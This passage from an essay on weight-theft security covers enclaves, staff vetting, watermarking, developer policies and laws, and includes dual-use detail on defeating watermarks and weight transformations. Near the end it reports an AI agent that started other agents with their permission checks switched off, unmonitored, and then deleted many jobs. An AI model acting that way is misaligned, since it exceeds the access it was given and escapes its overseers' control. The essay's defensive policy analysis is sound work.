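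Its central idea is a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", small isolated areas that hold the weights of any model the developer has judged dangerous enough to need one. Each enclave has to fit in one building. A company can have several, but may not connect them directly over a network. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Only tested and signed programs can run inside, and nobody may develop code there.

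The one-building rule stops an intruder from moving across the network from one full copy to the next, so it reduces the sites' shared risk. It doesn't reduce the number of places where a thief could start, because each new enclave is another building with a complete copy.

Staff are divided into five levels by what they can access. The company repeats everyone's background check every 13 to 18 months, most often at the top level. People at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and those at the next level must also report travel. Only top-level staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. One of them must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and they leave the exact bandwidth limits undecided.

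A public service could not adopt the whole design, because the isolated network has no parts that the public can reach. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the design mainly for companies that use their best models internally to automate AI research. But much of it doesn't depend on isolation. A global service could allow only signed programs on machines that hold weights, keep the weight stores at different sites disconnected from one another, and limit outgoing traffic in hardware. It could also deliver each new model to its sites on encrypted drives and send the keys separately, so that the main store would not need a fast outgoing connection. However, the operator could then no longer move a model to another continent within minutes when demand rises.

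The staffing rule is harder to apply to a large fleet. Each round-the-clock post takes about five employees, so keeping two people in the protected rooms takes about ten per site. Twenty sites would need about 200 people with the highest level of vetting. That is far more than the 20 people RAND would allow to copy the weights at SL3, although the 200 would have physical access and not necessarily permission to read the files. A developer could reduce this number by leaving the rooms locked and empty most of the time, or by serving its most dangerous models from only a few sites.

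In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for starting with small government-backed pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach Security Level 5. For the next few years, a public service will therefore have to choose individual measures from the draft.

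### A different mark for each site

Brown and colleagues make a forensic watermark by slightly changing selected weights in one layer. Together the changes encode 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data center or server. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on a single chip, so a developer could easily give every site its own mark.

They then trained the model further, as a thief might, on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The thief in their scenario would also compress the model heavily and repair it with up to a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as much as in the watermark test.

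Marking each site's copy differently may also help a thief who has copies from two sites. The thief can subtract one from the other to see which weights differ, then obscure the marks. The developer can make this harder with codes designed to resist such comparisons, but Brown and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

If a mark survives, the developer can use it to identify which site or partner to investigate, which may prevent a second theft from the same place. The mark may also deter an employee who expects the stolen file to become public. But the developer has to obtain the file to read the mark, and a spy agency that runs the model in secret will never publish it. A mark also doesn't stop a theft or bring the file back, as the Miqu leak showed.

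Brown and colleagues tried two other changes to the weights, with less success. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The other method has the server regularly transform its weights so that the model gives the same answers, but pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker could undo much of the transformation with standard mathematics and recover a working layer after a short period of training. Rebuilding a whole model was much harder, so the method might still slow down a thief who collects pieces from many servers.

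### The protections compared

| Protection | Part of the risk it reduces | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Partners' administrators and software, and nodes; adds a risk shared through chip makers | 1–3% slower answers when well configured | Asad and Grunseid measured the cost, not the security; researchers have broken it with and without physical access |
| Egress limits | Time to steal, at each node and site | Low for text and research results, high for pictures and video | The arithmetic is sound, but RAND's experts disagree about practical use |
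| Restricted interfaces | People | New research tools, less freedom | Expert judgment |
| Two-person approval | People, and shared systems that one person could change | Delays | Expert judgment; strong only with few approvers |
| Separate weight enclaves | Spread from one site to another | Slower releases, special buildings | A draft by Thiergart and colleagues, not a tested system |
| Graded staff vetting | People and sites | Repeated checks, fewer possible recruits | Uncertain without government help |
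| Watermarks that differ by site | Repeat thefts, and perhaps thefts by insiders | A tenth of a second of computing, separate files for each site | Brown and colleagues recovered marks after further training, but did not test removal |

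## What do developers and governments require?

Most of the protections that would stop the risk of theft from growing with copies, sites and staff are voluntary. Developers publish safety policies that describe their security, and several laws now require them to. The policies describe in some detail how dangerous a model must be before it gets stronger protection, but contain very little about how many sites or people may hold its weights.

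### What four developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. The policy sets no limit on copies, hosting partners or people with access. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten security controls, some of which restrict copying or access. Technical rules prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, a second employee must approve access requests, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

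OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company encrypts weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve that access. The framework gives no figures for any of these measures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 safety policy, had recommended that OpenAI name the attackers it planned to withstand and make the weights hard to download even for staff. Multi-party approval partly addresses the recommendation about downloads. On attackers, the new framework refers broadly to network, device and personnel risks.

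The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research; and SL4 for models that could automate it. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI, the developer of Grok, aimed for security that would stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models.

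| Developer | Limit on copies, partners or staff | Attackers covered | Insiders with high access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No number; approved storage locations only | Criminals, activists, corporate spies | Excluded |
| OpenAI | No number; several people approve access | Described in general terms | "Personnel risks" included, without detail |
| Google DeepMind | No number | Depends on the RAND level | Outside SL2, inside SL3 |
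| xAI | No number | Non-state actors | Not specified |

The entry for Google DeepMind follows from RAND's levels, which cover theft by insiders only at SL3 and above. A model that could help build a biological weapon would therefore get protection that isn't designed to stop a dishonest employee.

Anthropic looks worst in the last column partly because it is the most open about its limits. Developers that make only a vague promise to manage personnel risks may well have the same gap.

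### The people outside Anthropic's promise

Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. That month, when it first reported putting the standard into practice, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The February 2026 report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so "sophisticated" refers to permissions rather than skill. The definition covers most of the people counted as H in the layered formula.

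The policy's changelog gives two reasons. The first is that the weapons threat Anthropic considered involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than from theft. But one theft can also put a model in many people's hands, as the LLaMA and Miqu leaks did. The second reason is that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they do not change the risk much. That argument gets weaker as the company hires. In July 2026, Anthropic cited its growth when it stopped promising to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. The policy does not similarly tighten access to the weights as the company grows.

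*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect their internal models, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. That seems generous for Anthropic, which does not include the insiders best placed to steal model weights among the threats it protects against.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Because Anthropic promised to withstand corporate spies, the essay argues, it must also withstand spies at its hosts, which the essay considers unlikely. This conclusion depends on whether a cloud company's administrators count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic's commitment excludes those with access to the right machines. If they don't, Anthropic has promised to protect its weights from people who may control the underlying hardware. The distinction matters in practice because SpaceX,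 which leases Anthropic a site in Memphis, also owns xAI, a rival developer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become less specific about partners. The May 2025 version let the company deploy or store a model above a danger threshold only once the required safeguards were in place, and required it to document how models on a partner's machines would meet the standard. The current version assigns one senior official to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy.

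That change was part of a complete rewrite in February 2026, which separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a fair point about competition, but how easily Claude can be stolen depends on Anthropic's own security.

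OpenAI, by contrast, has tightened security, at least for one model. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra, then in development, might have reached "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, stricter isolation for Astra's research systems and fewer standing privileges. Many of Astra's jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI plans to revise its policy to match.

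### Europe's duty to count copies

The EU has the only rule in force that directly addresses the number of copies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security.

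Under that chapter, a developer keeps a secure internal registry that accounts for every stored copy of the weights, on all devices and at all locations. It must also:

- prevent copying to devices it doesn't manage, with an alert if someone tries;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory;
- use confidential computing where appropriate;
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights other than through a hardened interface.

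A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

The code calls these weights "unreleased", but the duties last until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. The code therefore still covers a model that millions of people use through an API, and a retired model whose backups nobody has erased. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

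A complete registry would answer most of the questions about fleet size that Anthropic's public documents leave open, but the registry is internal. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that a signatory's framework needs only a high-level description of its measures. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and fine developers, so its officials could learn how many copies exist even if the public cannot.

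The code sets no maximum for copies, sites or staff. Under the code, each developer names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, based on what its models can do. Anthropic's exclusion of high-access insiders fits poorly with this, though the company has some room to decide which insiders to include.

### Three state laws

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework that covers several topics, including how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The mention of internal parties is useful because it requires developers to write about their own staff. But the law does not require any specific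 protections, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak ones.

The word "unreleased" causes more difficulty in the California law than in the European code, because the California law doesn't explain it. It could mean weights that nobody can download, which would include Claude and GPT, or models that customers cannot use yet, which would exclude every model already in commercial use. The first reading seems more sensible, since a commercial model can be stolen just as easily as one awaiting release. OpenAI's framework also uses the word in its heading on weight protection.

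Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy agency could steal a leading model and use it secretly for years without the developer having to report the theft under that rule. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights. The European code also calls for a report on stolen weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

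New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 listed theft and accidental release of weights as reportable incidents if they showed an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act much closer to California's law, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach, and from 2028 it adds annual independent audits of large developers. For weight theft, the audits may matter more than any difference in wording. The NSA could not tell its auditors how many privileged users it had. An audit of an AI company could reveal similar confusion about copies or accounts, provided that the company's framework makes a claim about them that an auditor can check, rather than a vague promise to "manage access appropriately".

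### Export rules

For a few months in 2025, the United States restricted where developers could keep their model weights. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January, was the first American export rule to cover weights. It required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with the most compute, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries.

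The same rule limited where cloud companies could put their hardware. A company with general permission to build abroad could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and at most 7% in any single country outside that group. These limits applied to shares, so a company that doubled its computing power everywhere would still comply.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No general license requirement for weights appears to have replaced it. Ordinary export law still restricts transfers to embargoed countries, to blacklisted organizations and for certain military uses. The government can also apply export controls to particular models, as it did in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

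A developer can therefore put copies in most countries without first getting the US government's permission. Even the withdrawn rule would have done little to limit the number of copies, because it restricted which countries they could go to. In a permitted country, a developer could lawfully have kept copies at ten sites instead of one.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Developers could also shrink the fleet by not selling their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating this. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. They worried mainly about what the models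 might do, but a decision not to sell them would also affect the risk of theft.

If an internal-only model in the invented fleet needed two sites instead of 20 and 1,000 nodes instead of 10,000, with the same shared systems and the same 500 people, the chance of theft would fall from 5.0% to 3.2% a year. Most of the remaining risk would come from the shared systems and the staff, which the company needs whether or not it has customers. But a model too dangerous to sell would be a more valuable target. If that doubled each separate chance of theft, the total would be 6.3% a year, higher than the 5.0% for the commercial fleet.

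Unlike a public service, an internal model could be kept on an isolated network, as the SL5 draft proposes, and without outside hosts, but the developer has to choose to do this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes an unreleased model called "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic was keeping for its own use in the summer of 2026. It had the same ASL-3 protections as Anthropic's commercial models. Those protections do not cover state attackers or high-access insiders, who would be the most likely thieves of a model that no customer can reach.

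OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models that reach Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes this but notes that some internal models, such as versions with their safeguards removed for research, may never be tested against the threshold. It proposes that every internal model riskier than the best public one should have security that can stop standard operations by leading states. California's law also covers internal models to some extent. According to Anthropic, it requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

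Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and its recent experience supports this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's document of that name, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and nothing was monitoring any of them. The company noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

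An internal fleet may not stay small, either. Mills mentions that companies could keep a model in-house and still sell its work through products for science, mathematics or business. If those products sold well, the model would need more servers and perhaps outside hosts again.

### Does any rule tighten as the fleet grows?

| Rule | What brings stricter duties | What changes if the number of copies doubles |
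|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Capability, and in one case heavy reliance on the model | Nothing automatic |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies | Capability | Nothing automatic |
| EU code | Capability | The registry gets longer |
| State laws | Training computation and revenue | Nothing, once a developer is covered |
| 2025 export rule (withdrawn) | Training computation and destination | Nothing, if the shares abroad stay the same |

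No rule in force becomes stricter because a model runs in more places. Anthropic's policy has the closest wording, since it refers to "capability or usage" thresholds, but "usage" there means how much people rely on a model and what the model can access. Revenue can bring a developer under the state laws, and it is loosely related to fleet size because a company with more customers needs more servers. But once those laws apply, further growth adds no new duties.

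There is a good argument for basing security on capability, which largely determines how much harm a stolen model could do. A weak model at 100 sites may need less protection than a very dangerous one at two. A developer can use capability to decide how low the chance of theft should be, but how well it must guard each site also depends on the number of sites. If the invented fleet grew from 20 sites to 60 under the same rules, its chance of theft would rise from 5.0% to 8.7% a year. To keep it at 5.0%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site by about two-thirds.

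Anthropic warns in its August report, according to the same blog, that its attack surface grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven. The company already has to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A similar requirement before it sends weights to a new host would tie its policy to the growth of its computing fleet.
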